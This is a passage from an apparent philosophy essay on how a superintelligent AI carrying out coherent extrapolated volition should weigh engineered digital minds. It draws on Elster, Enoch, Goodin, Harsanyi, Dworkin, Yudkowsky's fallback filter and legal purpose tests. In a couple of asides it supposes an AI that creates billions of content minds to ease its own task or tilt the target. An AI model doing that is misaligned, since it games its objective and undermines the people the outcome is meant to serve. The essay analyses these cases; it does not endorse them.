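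Cleo fits this description well. She is content, and no part of her resents the wish about Mars. But extrapolation can more easily revise a preference that conflicts with the mind's other values. Bruno, whose creator made him envious, would probably drop his opposition to settling Mars because he disapproves of envy. Cleo has no such conflict, so her unified design is kinder to her but also makes the tilt more durable.

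AI developers already have to decide how much to shape their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company hopes training will produce. It comes close to both halves of the parity argument. Anthropic writes that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and it hopes Claude's choices can be Claude's own in the sense that they coherently express values Claude endorses. Anthropic also does not regard traits that emerge by default from training data as automatically truer or more up to Claude than traits it instils, and it considers leaving the default traits alone a choice it is responsible for.

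Anthropic also acknowledges in the constitution that training on the document influences whether Claude endorses it, so Anthropic does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got the values right. Cleo's contentment may be good for her, but her creator likewise cannot cite her approval of her own design as independent support for leaving Mars empty.

OpenAI put more emphasis on limiting independent goals. In the September 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, it ruled out pursuing additional goals, such as self-preservation, as ends in themselves, which is also a choice about motivation. Neither company proposed counting its models in anything like CEV, but their documents support Shulman and Bostrom's point that a developer cannot avoid shaping what it builds.

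### Equal status without equal weight

The parity argument makes a good case that designed minds can have the same moral status as humans. If Cleo can suffer, her pain matters as much as similar pain in Hugh or Dora, whatever her creator's motives. But the argument's conclusion is about weight, so its premise about present features has to hold for weight as well as for status, and ontogeny non-discrimination does not guarantee that.

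A person can have full moral status without having a vote, as a six-year-old does. A tourist has the same moral status as the citizens of the country she is visiting but no say in its elections. Equal moral status does not require equal resources either. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* gives the example of disability benefits, which few people consider unfair to those who do not receive them.

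Bostrom and Shulman give several reasons for treating beings of equal status differently. The beings' interests may differ, as when a life-saving treatment would give a young person many more years than an old one. Someone may have made a promise to only one of them, or be the parent of only one. The reason closest to Cleo's case concerns illegally mass-produced copies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest there could be overriding practical grounds for giving these copies less political power than similar minds with a different origin, to reduce both the incentive to make them and the consequences if someone does.

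Suppose the valley adopts a rule that gives all 3,000 digital minds the same legal protection from pain, deletion and forced labour as the human residents. Under the rule, if the dam would flood their computers, they get the same compensation as a family whose house is flooded. But the minds and the resident who made them share one vote on whether to build the dam. The minds then have equal status and unequal weight without contradiction, so equal status does not entail equal weight.

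Getting from equal moral status to an equal say requires an additional premise, such as "beings with equal moral status are entitled to an equal say in everything that affects them". Moret's warning about protection at other people's discretion is one way to support it. The danger is real, and governments have often used practical excuses to keep people powerless. But the warning mainly supports giving designed minds secure power over their own treatment, such as a veto on changes to their legal protection, and gives less support to letting 3,000 of them decide the future of the river because one resident had spare hardware.

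Bostrom's 2001 principles support a similar conclusion. He held that nobody should create beings who are likely to harm the interests of existing people, but that such beings belong to the moral community once they exist. He also held that creators share responsibility for what their creations do, to the extent that they controlled what the creations would be like, and that this does not reduce the creations' own responsibility. A rule that makes the resident share a vote with the minds would treat the shift in the target as partly his doing, while recognizing that the minds' wishes are also their own.

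A defender of parity can still object that two identical minds, Cleo and Dora, would have different weights through no merit or fault of their own. Cleo would have a thousandth of a vote and Dora a full one because somebody planned Cleo but not Dora. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that, so far as duties depend on moral status, people should treat an artificial mind just as they would treat an identical natural mind "in a similar situation". One could answer that Cleo's situation is different because counting her fully would reward her creator and encourage others to copy him. That may be a good enough reason for the rule, but it means reducing Cleo's vote to influence other people's behaviour.

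## Adaptive preferences and preference laundering as precedents

Cutting Cleo's vote to discourage other creators would be easier to defend if her wish itself were also flawed. Philosophers and economists have long argued that some wishes deserve less weight than others. Writers on adaptive preferences distrust wishes that people form by adjusting to what they can get, while those on preference laundering want to clean up or discard certain wishes before a group combines them. If either approach gave a reason to discount Cleo's wish for an empty Mars, and the same reason applied to humans, an AI could screen designed minds without a special rule against them.

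### Learning to want less

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster took his main example from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has learned nothing about their taste and stops wanting them only because he can't have them. Elster used the term "adaptive preference" only for changes that happen unconsciously, and called deliberate changes "character planning". By his test, a preference is suspect if it comes from an unconscious process that stops people wanting what is out of reach. Cleo passes because she never wanted anyone to settle Mars, so she had no such desire to lose.

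The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about people who adapt to severe deprivation. Sen cited a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although widows were often badly deprived. Nussbaum described malnourished women near Mahabubnagar, in southern India, who had no reliable clean water and seemed to feel no anger about it. After a government programme taught them more about their situation, they began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. On this view, a preference is suspect if someone has learned from deprivation to want less than she needs. Cleo's preferences are not suspect by this standard either, since she is not deprived and is not asking for less for herself.

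Serene Khader worried that such accounts could make deprived people look like passive victims, when many are making the best of bad options. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she treats a preference as suspect if it is bad for the person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. Cleo's preference does not meet this test, because an empty Mars does her no harm and better conditions would not change her mind.

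Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational. Someone who cannot become a concert pianist, for example, may be wise to come to prefer teaching. His test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection, and Cleo endorses hers. Shulman and Bostrom consider a similar requirement, that a preference counts towards a mind's well-being only if the mind also wants to have it. They think a digital mind could probably meet this requirement.

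According to *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), philosophers disagree about what makes adaptive preferences a problem. Dale Dorsey thinks the category is a distraction, because saying that a preference is adaptive does not explain what is wrong with it. The cases from India support him to some extent, since the hunger and the dirty water seem the most troubling part of them, and Cleo suffers from nothing like that.

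### Preferences that come from injustice

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, discusses a woman who grows up in a society where wives often go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She does the same and wholeheartedly approves. Her wish fits her other desires, so Frankfurt's theory would count it as fully autonomous. Enoch thinks this is wrong, because the absence of inner protest may show how deep the oppression goes. He proposes a test that might identify cases like hers.

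Enoch holds that a preference is less autonomous to the extent that injustice towards the person shaped it. He looks at how the preference arose because its content cannot be the whole problem either. A woman might go hungry out of love in a society that did not expect women to, and he would not call her choice a failure of autonomy.

Enoch's test typically requires an injustice to the mind that has the preference, so whether Cleo fails depends on whether her creator wronged *her*, even if tilting the target wrongs 8 billion humans. The injustice must also shape the preference in the right way. Enoch imagines being kidnapped and locked in a room with a piano for years, where he comes to love playing it. His love of music is no less his own because the kidnapping led to it. Similarly, if Cleo's creator had wronged her by making her work without pay, that might have nothing to do with her views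 on Mars.

Enoch adds that the injustice cannot be the same attack on autonomy that it is meant to explain. A critic therefore cannot say that the creator wronged Cleo simply by giving her a wish that is not her own, and must identify a separate wrong, such as the permanently unequal relation between designer and designed person that Habermas feared.

If there was such a wrong, the discount could be large. For Enoch, it depends on how serious the injustice was and how far it outweighed other influences, and Cleo's creator chose her wish outright. A person can sometimes repair the defect by learning where a preference came from and then making it her own, but only if the motives behind her endorsement don't have the same defect. Cleo knows her history and approves of it, but her creator also chose the motives that lead her to approve. Her endorsement might therefore be enough for Bruckner's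 test but not for Enoch's.

*When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew 2024) raises two objections to Enoch's test. One concerns a gay man in a violently homophobic society who has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He finds that he cannot end the oppression by himself, reluctantly joins a group of activists, and comes to value working with them for its own sake. Injustice towards him produced this preference, yet it seems to be his own.

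The other objection is that the test may be circular. Whether a society is unjust depends partly on whether its members get what they want, but which of their wants count depends on whether the society is unjust. Pettigrew imagines a system perfectly designed to give people the preferences it will then satisfy, and suggests there may be no fact about whether it oppresses them. An AI that filled an open base with minds content with whatever it provided would be such a system. Enoch's test might not determine whether those minds' preferences count, even though they could shift the target a great deal.

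Even a clear verdict would not settle how much weight a wish should have. Enoch writes mainly about consent and interference. He argues that when injustice has shaped a choice, one important reason to leave the person alone weakens or disappears. This is not itself a reason to interfere, and other reasons for restraint may remain. Pettigrew asks whether a group should include adaptive preferences when it combines its members' wishes, but leaves the question open.

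### Two meanings of laundering

*Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 1995) comes closer to addressing that question. If we consider only how satisfied people are, we cannot distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging a sadist. The usual remedy is to give people rights, which forbid some outcomes no matter how many people want them. Goodin calls this filtering the outputs of a decision. He would rather filter the inputs, by excluding "dirty" preferences or cleaning them before they are counted. One of his reasons is that a government disrespects a person when it counts someone else's wish to humiliate them, even if a right later prevents the humiliation.

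Most of Goodin's grounds for laundering come from a person's own preferences:

- People's choices can misrepresent what they want, for example because they lack information.
- People may wish that they did not have a preference, as Bruno does with his envy.
- A preference may conflict with something that the person's other preferences imply. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt may have plans that depend on staying healthy.
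- People may agree to give up their wishes to meddle in one another's lives, as long as everyone does.

The first three grounds don't apply to Cleo, who understands the facts and has no conflicting wishes. The fourth might persuade people who have lives of their own to protect from meddling. But if Cleo cares only about Mars, she gains nothing from the agreement and has no reason to join it.

Goodin's final ground is that some wishes conflict with the reason for combining wishes. If people count one another's wishes out of sympathy, for example, they need not count a wish to be cruel. This could apply to Cleo only if her wish conflicted with the purpose of CEV, which is to discover what a population wants. A critic might say that it does because her creator has used her to change the answer, but this is an objection to what her creator did and not to the wish itself, since other members also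 want Mars left empty.

Goodin uses "laundering" to mean cleaning, but a creator can also launder a preference as people launder money, to hide where it came from. In the valley, the resident's wish for the dam starts as one man's opinion. He gives it to 3,000 minds, the AI extrapolates their preferences, and the result looks like the considered judgment of 3,001 individuals. Extrapolation may clean the minds' preferences in Goodin's sense, by removing their mistakes, and still help hide the source, because it leaves the engineered preference in place.

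### Excluding malice

The economist John Harsanyi proposed both to idealize preferences, much as extrapolation does, and to exclude some of them. In his essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he distinguishes the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for making a rational choice.

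Harsanyi did not expect it to remove every objectionable wish. He would exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice even when they are among a person's true preferences. He thought people's moral commitments to one another rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of spite. The malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", and his other wishes count as usual.

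Some utilitarians have thought such a rule unnecessary in practice. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) describes Bernard Williams's example of a majority so prejudiced that they find the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. A simple sum of everyone's satisfaction might favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare replied to such cases that no real bigots have desires strong enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang points out that the desires need not be unusually strong if there are enough bigots for each victim.

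Suppose that expelling 1,000 people would take 5,000 units of satisfaction from each of them and give one unit to each bigot. With more than 5 million bigots, the expulsion would increase total satisfaction. Hare could have called this ratio of bigots to victims far-fetched in some human societies, but a creator with enough hardware could make enough bigots to reach it.

Harsanyi's rule would stop such a creator, no matter how many bigots there were. It would also deny influence to minds designed to want a hell for everyone else. The rule does not depend on who made a mind, and it treats a cruel human the same as a cruel digital mind.

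But it does not apply to Cleo, who wishes nobody harm. A creator can also replace a malicious wish with an innocent one that has the same effect, for example by making minds that love lakes and want one where the minority lives, rather than minds that want to be rid of the minority. Harsanyi saw that malice might be only one kind of illegitimate interest and thought a satisfactory theory of the other kinds would be a major step forward, but he did not offer one.

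### External preferences and double counting

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what people themselves will have or enjoy, from external preferences, about what others should get. He argued that counting external preferences can give some people more than their share of influence.

Suppose Rosa and Omar want the same plot of land equally badly. Their neighbour Lena has no use for it but wants Rosa to have it because they belong to the same church. If all three wishes count, Rosa gets the land by two to one. On Dworkin's view, her interest is then counted twice, once through her own wish and once through Lena's, and Omar has lost because of his religion. If only personal preferences count, Lena's wish is excluded and Rosa and Omar are tied.

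H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that this is not double counting. Lena's wish counts once, as hers, and ignoring it means she does not count at all. Which of them is right depends on the purpose of the count. Lena's wish is irrelevant if the aim is to share out land according to how much each person has at stake, but leaving her out gives the wrong answer if the aim is to find out what the neighbourhood wants.

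Dworkin's complaint fits some designed minds well. If the valley resident gave 3,000 minds a wish that he should get whatever he wants, his one interest in the dam would count 3,001 times. But he could easily make their preference personal, for example by running the minds on computers that will need the dam's electricity. Dworkin would also discount personal preferences that depend on external ones, such as a racist's wish to study only with white classmates, but this would not cover the minds' need for electricity, which doesn't depend on any such attitude to other people.

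A preference about the target is almost always external in Dworkin's sense, since it concerns what a powerful AI should do for everyone. Cleo will never go to Mars, so her wish is only about what others may do there. The same is true of a human's hope that people will settle Mars long after her death. Wishes about who should have weight are also external, including a human's wish to keep new minds out of the base.

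An AI that ignored all external preferences would therefore lose most of the information it needed. One commenter on Arbital argues that, from an altruistic point of view, people's preferences about the wider world are the ones that really matter. The case for a humans-only base also relies on external preferences, because only they would lead a target with that base to protect animals or digital minds for their own sake.

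Chang's general approach suggests a milder filter. He argues that fairness principles need to apply only when preferences conflict and somebody invokes the principles for protection. An AI could then ignore Cleo's wish when granting it would deprive humans of something, but keep a planet empty for her if nobody else wanted it.

### Yudkowsky's fallback

Yudkowsky proposed a filter for CEV itself, to deal with what Arbital calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that even after ideal reflection, 90% of humanity would favour a world in which they had rights themselves but were free to create artificial people and hurt them. They would want this so much that a parliament could not protect the artificial people, even if the other 10% strongly objected. He suggests the following procedure:

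1. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes. If anyone's choices would depend on worries about the later check, the AI removes those worries.
2. The AI extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, with more weight for larger contributions. They can accept or reject the first result but not amend it.
3. If they accept it, the AI carries it out. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but drops any part of a mind that would act alone and without concern for others if it had unchecked power.
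4. The contributors vote on the second result. If they reject this too, the AI shuts down safely and people decide what to do next.

Yudkowsky sees "poetic justice" in the third step. People whose wishes are dropped might complain that the AI's builders have no right to do this unilaterally, but those wishes would themselves unilaterally override everyone else. As with Harsanyi's rule, the AI drops only some of a person's wishes.

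The fallback starts with existing humans, so it would leave Cleo out regardless of her character. If designers used the same filter with an open base, it would exclude minds that want to hurt others, as well as a Cleo who cared only about Mars, since with unchecked power she would ignore what settlers wanted. It would even exclude a harmless mind that wanted only fourteen stars to exist, because that mind cares about nobody. If an AI created 80 billion such minds to make its task easier, the filter would give them no weight.

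A creator who expected the filter could give Cleo some concern for others. With unchecked power, she might then make everyone on Earth healthy and rich but still keep them off Mars. Cleo would pass, since the filter drops only those parts of a mind that lack such concern. But the scheme would become riskier for the creator, because a Cleo who cared about would-be settlers might change her mind during extrapolation.

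The filter might not run, because the contributors' check is meant for disasters. The contributors must decide whether the first result is too horrible to allow, and the AI excludes from their judgment any thought that the fallback might be better. They would probably find a future in which humans flourish everywhere except on Mars not horrible enough to reject, even if they knew that designed minds had tilted the result and they themselves would have preferred the original. Digital minds that had helped build the AI might also count as contributors, in which case their creator could tilt the check.

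Arbital also discusses giving the check to a single volunteer, who would see the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop". The volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop", so that the builders learn nothing else and are not tempted to adjust the result to suit themselves. The volunteer could look for signs of a tilt, but would have to object strongly to an empty Mars to choose death over letting the AI proceed.

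### Who benefits from the filter

Nussbaum declined to take the women near Mahabubnagar at their word because she wanted them to have clean water. Most of Goodin's grounds also concern the person's own good, since he thinks people will often come to be grateful to officials who overruled their mistaken preferences. Discounting Cleo's wish would open Mars to humans but would not help Cleo, who would be worse off by her own standards even if she reflected on them for a thousand years.

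Harsanyi's and Dworkin's exclusions are closer precedents in this respect, because they protect people from one another's wishes. But they depend on what a wish is about, so they treat Cleo the same as Hugh, whose parents raised him to love untouched landscapes. Enoch's test depends on where a preference came from, but for the sake of the person who has it. A filter that protected others by discounting Cleo's wish because of its origin would combine features of both traditions, and neither provides the whole argument for it.

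Using Enoch's test to set weights could also be cruel. The woman who goes hungry for her family would lose influence because other people had treated her unjustly, while those people could keep theirs. Enoch does not draw this conclusion, and he stresses that finding a preference less than autonomous is no insult to the person who has it, but losing influence over a target that will shape the whole future would still be a second injury to her.

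Many human wishes would also fail a strict filter. Enoch accepts that, on a broad enough view of injustice, many human preferences are less than fully autonomous. Almost everyone has external preferences. Few people with unchecked power would work out what 8 billion others would want on reflection, so most humans might fail a filter that required this rather than just concern for others.

Designed minds could do better, because a creator can build them to pass. If human support for settling Mars averages +0.2, canceling it takes 1.6 billion minds like Cleo. Suppose a strict filter drops the views of 60% of humans about Mars, the rest still average +0.2, and every designed mind passes. The creator would then need only 640 million designed minds, so the filter would have made the task easier.

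Harsanyi's rule does best on these tests. It openly protects others, applies to humans and digital minds alike, and still counts a person's other wishes. Few humans should lose much under it, because most of what people want is not malicious. Yudkowsky's fallback is also worth keeping to guard against an appalling result, although it would not prevent a modest shift in the target.

The work on adaptive preferences helps with a different case, where an engineered preference harms the mind that holds it. Suppose a creator makes a mind that is content with endless work and no rest, although rest would make its life much better. By Sen and Nussbaum's reasoning, its contentment would not show that it had enough, and an AI that cared about the mind's welfare should offer it more than it asked for. Discounting an adaptive preference is meant to benefit whoever holds it, and in this case it would.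 Cleo's wish for an empty Mars is neither cruel nor bad for her, so the case for discounting it has to rest on something else, such as her creator's motive.

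## Screening minds by their creator's intention

Cleo and Dora have identical minds, so to discount only Cleo, an AI could look at why each exists. Cleo's creator made her to change the target, whereas Dora's design came from a random-number generator. But people often act for several reasons, so the AI needs a rule about how much the motive of changing the target must have mattered.

### Three tests of purpose

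Suppose a creator places a value of *v* on the influence that a mind's weight will bring, and *u* on everything else about the mind, such as its work or its company. If the mind costs *c*, the creator makes it only if *u* + *v* is at least *c*. An AI could then screen minds with one of three tests.

- **Sole-purpose test.** A mind fails if influence was the creator's only reason for making it, so that *v* is above zero and *u* is zero.
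- **Main-purpose test.** A mind fails if influence was one of the creator's main reasons. This needs a dividing line, which I will put at one-third of *u* + *v*.
- **But-for test.** A mind fails if the creator would not have made it without the influence, so that *u* is less than *c*.

The next table applies the tests to five cases. It uses invented dollar values per mind to show how much each reason matters to the creator, though parents don't think of their children in dollars.

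| Case | Other value (*u*) | Influence (*v*) | Cost (*c*) | Sole purpose | Main purpose | But-for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faction's bulk order | 0 | 5,000 | 1,000 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Company's workers | 4,000 | 0 | 1,000 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Parent's digital child | 300,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bookkeepers with a hidden purpose | 900 | 600 | 1,000 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
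| Guardians of human rights | 500 | 2,000 | 1,000 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The faction wants a billion minds like Cleo and has no other use for them. The company's workers all lean against settling Mars, but this leaning arose in training and nobody has noticed it. The parent wants a child to love and hopes it will come to care about wild planets. The bookkeepers do useful work, but their creator also gave them a wish for an empty Mars. The guardians are contented minds. Their creators want them to be happy, but mainly want them to protect humans.

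The sole-purpose test catches only the faction, which could evade it by having its minds do a little useful work. The but-for test is harder to evade, but it gets weaker as minds get cheaper. The bookkeepers fail it at $1,000 each because their work alone isn't worth that cost, but they would pass at $100 each, even though their creator's motives had not changed.

The main-purpose test does not depend on cost, but minds that someone would have made anyway can fail it. In the earlier model of a race, each faction valued control of the target at $10¹⁵, and the first extra mind brought influence worth $125,000. If the company belonged to such a faction and knew about its workers' leaning, influence would account for 97% of a worker's value to it. The workers would fail the test, even though their labour alone was worth four times their cost.

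The but-for test can be harsh in other cases. A parent who wanted two children might have a third only because of the cause, yet love that child as much as the others. The third child would fail the test, as would some children whom human parents raise for political ends.

An AI could apply the tests to a single wish instead of a whole mind. Suppose bookkeepers would be profitable without any view about Mars, and their creator adds a wish about Mars at no extra cost. The minds pass the but-for test, but the wish fails it because they would not have had it without the creator's political aim. The AI could then ignore that wish and count their others in full. Testing wishes separately also helps with a company that discovers its workers' leaning and leaves it alone. If the company would have corrected an opposite leaning, its motive explains why this one remains.

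### Minds built to protect people

The guardians are a hard case because their purpose is influence, yet many people would approve of it. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to digital minds that benefit far more from each resource, and giving humans 0.01% and the digital minds the rest. Advanced technology could make the world so rich that the last option would be nearly ideal for both groups. The digital minds could later take the humans' share, so Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a supermajority of contented digital minds could design later generations to uphold the arrangement.

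They defend such protection by pointing out that many people think it is acceptable to support minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

Suppose an open base contains 8 billion humans and 100 billion digital minds that want the humans' property. Under majority voting, humans would need more than 92 billion guardians to keep their property. If the AI required 90% agreement to change property rights, about 3.1 billion guardians would be enough to block the change.

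A strict main-purpose or but-for test would exclude these guardians along with the faction's minds. This treats good and bad motives alike, but it could leave humans worse off than no test would. If companies made the 100 billion other minds as workers, those minds would pass and could still take everything.

The AI could exempt protective purposes, but any faction can describe its purpose as protective. Cleo's creator, for example, wants to protect a planet. Shulman and Bostrom describe the guardians' task as preserving human "property rights and social privilege", and they ask whether discriminating between humans and digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Bostrom and Shulman also note that people could use exact copies of committed minds to enforce either minority rights or tyrannical rule. An exemption for minds that defend existing rights would be more precise,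 but it would favour whoever owned the most when the rule took effect.

A fairer exemption would apply to any group in danger of losing basic protections to a larger group. The smaller group could create guardians, whose weight would count only on those protections. Humans could use the exemption once digital minds outnumbered them, and before then a few thousand digital minds could use it to protect themselves from deletion. The guardians could defend a decent standard of living, but not every fortune, and they could not vote on how Mars is used.

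The two sides would still disagree about what counts as basic. They could instead require that both sides approve before anyone creates guardians, much as Bostrom and Shulman want several stakeholders to supervise AI security forces jointly. The guardians' own approval would not be enough. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is an unreliable safeguard when someone has engineered it.

### New parties in court

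American courts have dealt with people who create new legal persons to gain an advantage. Federal courts can hear many disputes between citizens of different states that would otherwise belong in state courts. Under *Parties collusively joined or made* (28 U.S.C. 1359, 1948), a federal court has no jurisdiction if someone has "improperly or collusively made or joined" a party to obtain it.

The Supreme Court had already faced this problem in *Lehigh Mining and Manufacturing Company v. Kelly* (1895). A Virginia company claimed land that Virginians occupied. Its stockholders set up a Pennsylvania company, gave it the land and had it sue in federal court a month later. They admitted that they did this to get the case into federal court. The Court refused to allow the suit. The Virginia company still existed, the new company had paid nothing for the land, and the same stockholders could make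 it return the land.

In 1928 the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in a case about a Kentucky taxi company. The owners expected Kentucky's courts to reject an exclusive contract with a railway, so they set up a Tennessee company, transferred the business to it and dissolved the old one. The new company then made the contract and sued a competitor in federal court. The Court accepted the case because the transfer was real, and said that courts would not inquire into the motives behind it.

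The owners in both cases wanted access to federal court, so motive alone cannot explain the different results. The outcome depended on whether the new company had really taken over the old one's interest. By that standard, Cleo should count, because she herself wants an empty Mars and would still want it if her creator changed his mind. A mind that wanted only whatever its creator wanted would look more like a front for its creator.

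The front was more obvious in *Kramer v. Caribbean Mills, Inc.* (1969), where a Panamanian company transferred a claim to a Texas lawyer for $1 and he promised to return 95% of any net recovery. The Supreme Court treated this as manufacturing jurisdiction. In *Fugedi v. Initram* (2025), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a Michigan trustee's lawsuit over property in Houston because people in Texas had appointed him to get the case into federal court. The court cited some earlier judges who looked for arrangements with this "primary aim" and others who looked for arrangements with this "sole function", so the same short law has supported two of the three purpose tests.

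Congress later passed a rule that stops companies from repeating the taxi owners' plan, whatever their motives. Since 1958, a corporation has counted as a citizen of both the state where it has its main place of business and any state where it is incorporated. A taxi company based in Kentucky is therefore a citizen of Kentucky even if its owners incorporate it in Tennessee.

### Marriages and taxes

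Immigration officials also have to distinguish genuine relationships from those people enter for an advantage. The European Union's free-movement directive, quoted by the EFTA Court (2021), refers to marriages of convenience contracted "for the sole purpose" of gaining the right to move and live in another country. Under a draft handbook quoted by The Local, an immigration advantage does not by itself make a marriage one of convenience. According to EU Law Analysis, UK judges often replaced the sole-purpose test with a primary-purpose test.

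American immigration law applies a primary-purpose test to marriages. In the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Laureano* (1983), a man withdrew his first application for his wife's residence, saying he had married her as a favour so she could stay in Puerto Rico. He applied again four months later but did not provide enough evidence to overcome that admission. The Board said the central question was whether the couple intended to establish a life together when they married.

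A couple can intend to live together and still marry mainly for a visa. In *R v. Immigration Appeal Tribunal, Ex parte Vinod Bhatia*, the court treated the couple's intention to live together and their main reason for marrying as separate questions under British rules, so a genuine marriage could still fail the primary-purpose test. The Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, defended the test in Parliament as "an important safeguard against abuse" (Hansard, 1991). A minister in the next government called it "arbitrary, unfair and ineffective" and said it had penalised genuine marriages and divided families (Hansard, 1997). The government abolished the test, but officials could still refuse entry if they doubted that a marriage was genuine or that the couple intended to live together permanently (Hansard, 2002).

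Britain's experience supports asking whether a relationship is real, not whether it also brings some other advantage. A digital child whose parent loves it should keep its weight even if the parent also hopes it will support a cause. But the comparison is less helpful for Cleo, who is a real mind whatever her creator intended, just as the Tennessee company was a real company.

Tax law gives more support to a test of purpose. Section 269 of the US tax code lets officials deny certain tax benefits when someone acquires a company with the principal purpose of avoiding tax. The regulations define this as a purpose that exceeds any other in importance. A multilateral tax convention that countries began signing in 2017 has a broader test. A treaty benefit can be denied if obtaining it was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement, unless granting the benefit would fit the object and purpose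 of the treaty.

That exception could help with guardians, because an AI could ask whether counting them would serve the purpose of an open base. If the purpose is to protect every sentient being, some guardians might qualify. If it is to discover what an existing population wants, they probably would not. Under tax law, too, officials can use a purpose test without proving that a transaction is fake. But a mind that loses its weight may lose its say over the entire future, which is far more serious than a company paying more tax because it lost a deduction.

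### Voters whom others fear

A purpose test could become a way to exclude minds because of what they want. *Carrington v. Rash* (1965) illustrates this danger. A soldier had moved to Texas, bought a house in El Paso for his family and started a small business, but the state's constitution barred him from voting because he had not lived in Texas when he joined the army. The state feared that large numbers of soldiers could take over local elections, and that a base commander might influence their votes.

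The Supreme Court ruled that Texas could require soldiers to be genuine residents, but could not exclude them "because of the way they may vote". It also objected that soldiers had no chance to prove that Texas was their home. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, partly because he thought Texas could reasonably avoid the expense of sorting the few permanent residents from the many temporary ones.

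The ruling supports giving each mind a chance to challenge a presumption about its creator's motive. Harlan's concern about administrative cost would hardly apply to an AI that can extrapolate billions of minds. But the ruling does not prove that Cleo deserves weight. It protected people who met the ordinary conditions for voting, while the conditions for joining the base are still in dispute. Also, no commander had created the soldiers or chosen their political views.

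A purpose test differs in principle from Texas's rule because it would exclude Cleo but keep Hugh, although both want Mars left empty. But in practice the best evidence against Cleo's creator might be that all the minds he made share his view. An AI that relied too heavily on such evidence would still exclude minds for how they would vote.

### The mind did not choose its maker's motive

Cleo can object that she has done nothing wrong. American marriage fraud law mostly concerns people who took part in the fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Marriage Fraud* lists a penalty of up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine for knowingly marrying to evade immigration law. Participants can also face a permanent bar on later family visa petitions, according to CLINIC, an immigration law network. Cleo is more like the couple's child, who had no part in their plan.

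The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co.* (1972). Louisiana had given children born outside marriage a weaker claim to compensation after their father's death. The Court held that punishing children for their parents' conduct was unjust and did not effectively deter the parents.

One reply is that discounting Cleo would not be a punishment. If someone innocently buys a stolen painting, the owner can usually get it back even though the buyer did nothing wrong. Counting Cleo also reduces other innocent minds' share of the weight. But the buyer loses only a painting and can still vote, whereas Cleo could lose all her influence over the target. The reply is stronger if the AI ignores only her wish about Mars and still securely protects her own interests.

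Another reply is that the deterrent could work much better than Louisiana's. Few couples base the decision to have a child on the compensation the child might receive, but a faction that makes minds only for their weight has no reason to make minds that will be given no weight. If factions believe the rule will be applied, minds like Cleo may never exist to suffer under it. The rule still has to be fair to those who do exist, because some creators will make such minds anyway, hoping to escape detection.

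Cleo also doesn't have to accept the rule just because she would not exist without her creator's plan. If a couple had a child only to get help on their farm, the child would owe her existence to that purpose, but it would not give her parents the right to take her vote or make her work without pay.

### Mixed and hidden motives

Courts often infer motives from circumstances. The Fifth Circuit noted that the Michigan trustee had met the trust's beneficiary less than two months before his appointment, had no special experience and seemed to do only what his lawyers told him. The dispute was entirely local, and nobody gave a believable innocent reason for choosing him. An AI could similarly consider why a bookkeeping firm had ordered far more minds than it had work for, or why minds made for bookkeeping needed strong opinions about Mars.

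Such clues can mislead. The draft EU handbook listed money problems, few wedding guests and very different cultural backgrounds among the possible warning signs of a marriage of convenience, but these also describe many happy marriages. Clever cheats can also avoid the obvious signs. Interviewers may be unable to expose sham couples who have prepared well or been coached, according to a UK government inspection report.

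An AI capable of CEV might judge creators' intentions better by examining their minds directly. It would already need detailed models of those minds if the creators belonged to the extrapolation base. But a creator could die, delete the relevant memories or use intermediaries. For example, a faction might pay a toy company $200 for every digital pet that dislikes the idea of settling Mars. The company's only motive would be money, so the AI would also have to consider the faction's purpose.

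Mixed motives would remain a problem even if the AI could read every mind. A creator may not know whether they would have made a digital child if they hadn't hoped it would share their cause. The AI would have to predict a choice the creator never faced, and a small error could decide whether the child's wishes counted at all. The AI could reduce the harm from such errors by giving the child's wishes gradually less weight the more the creator was motivated by influence, instead of excluding the child at a fixed threshold.

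Someone must also bear the burden of proof. Under Britain's primary-purpose rule, foreign partners who applied to enter the country had to prove that they were not marrying mainly to get in. Asking Cleo to prove what her dead creator did not intend would be worse. But if the AI had to prove the motive beyond doubt, the best-hidden schemes would succeed. The US Supreme Court divided the burden in *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), after a teacher lost his job for reasons that included telling a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress. The teacher had to show that his protected speech was a substantial reason for the decision, and the school could then show that it would have made the same decision anyway. An AI could similarly require evidence of an influence motive before asking a creator to show that the minds would have existed without that motive.

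### Judges with a stake in the answer

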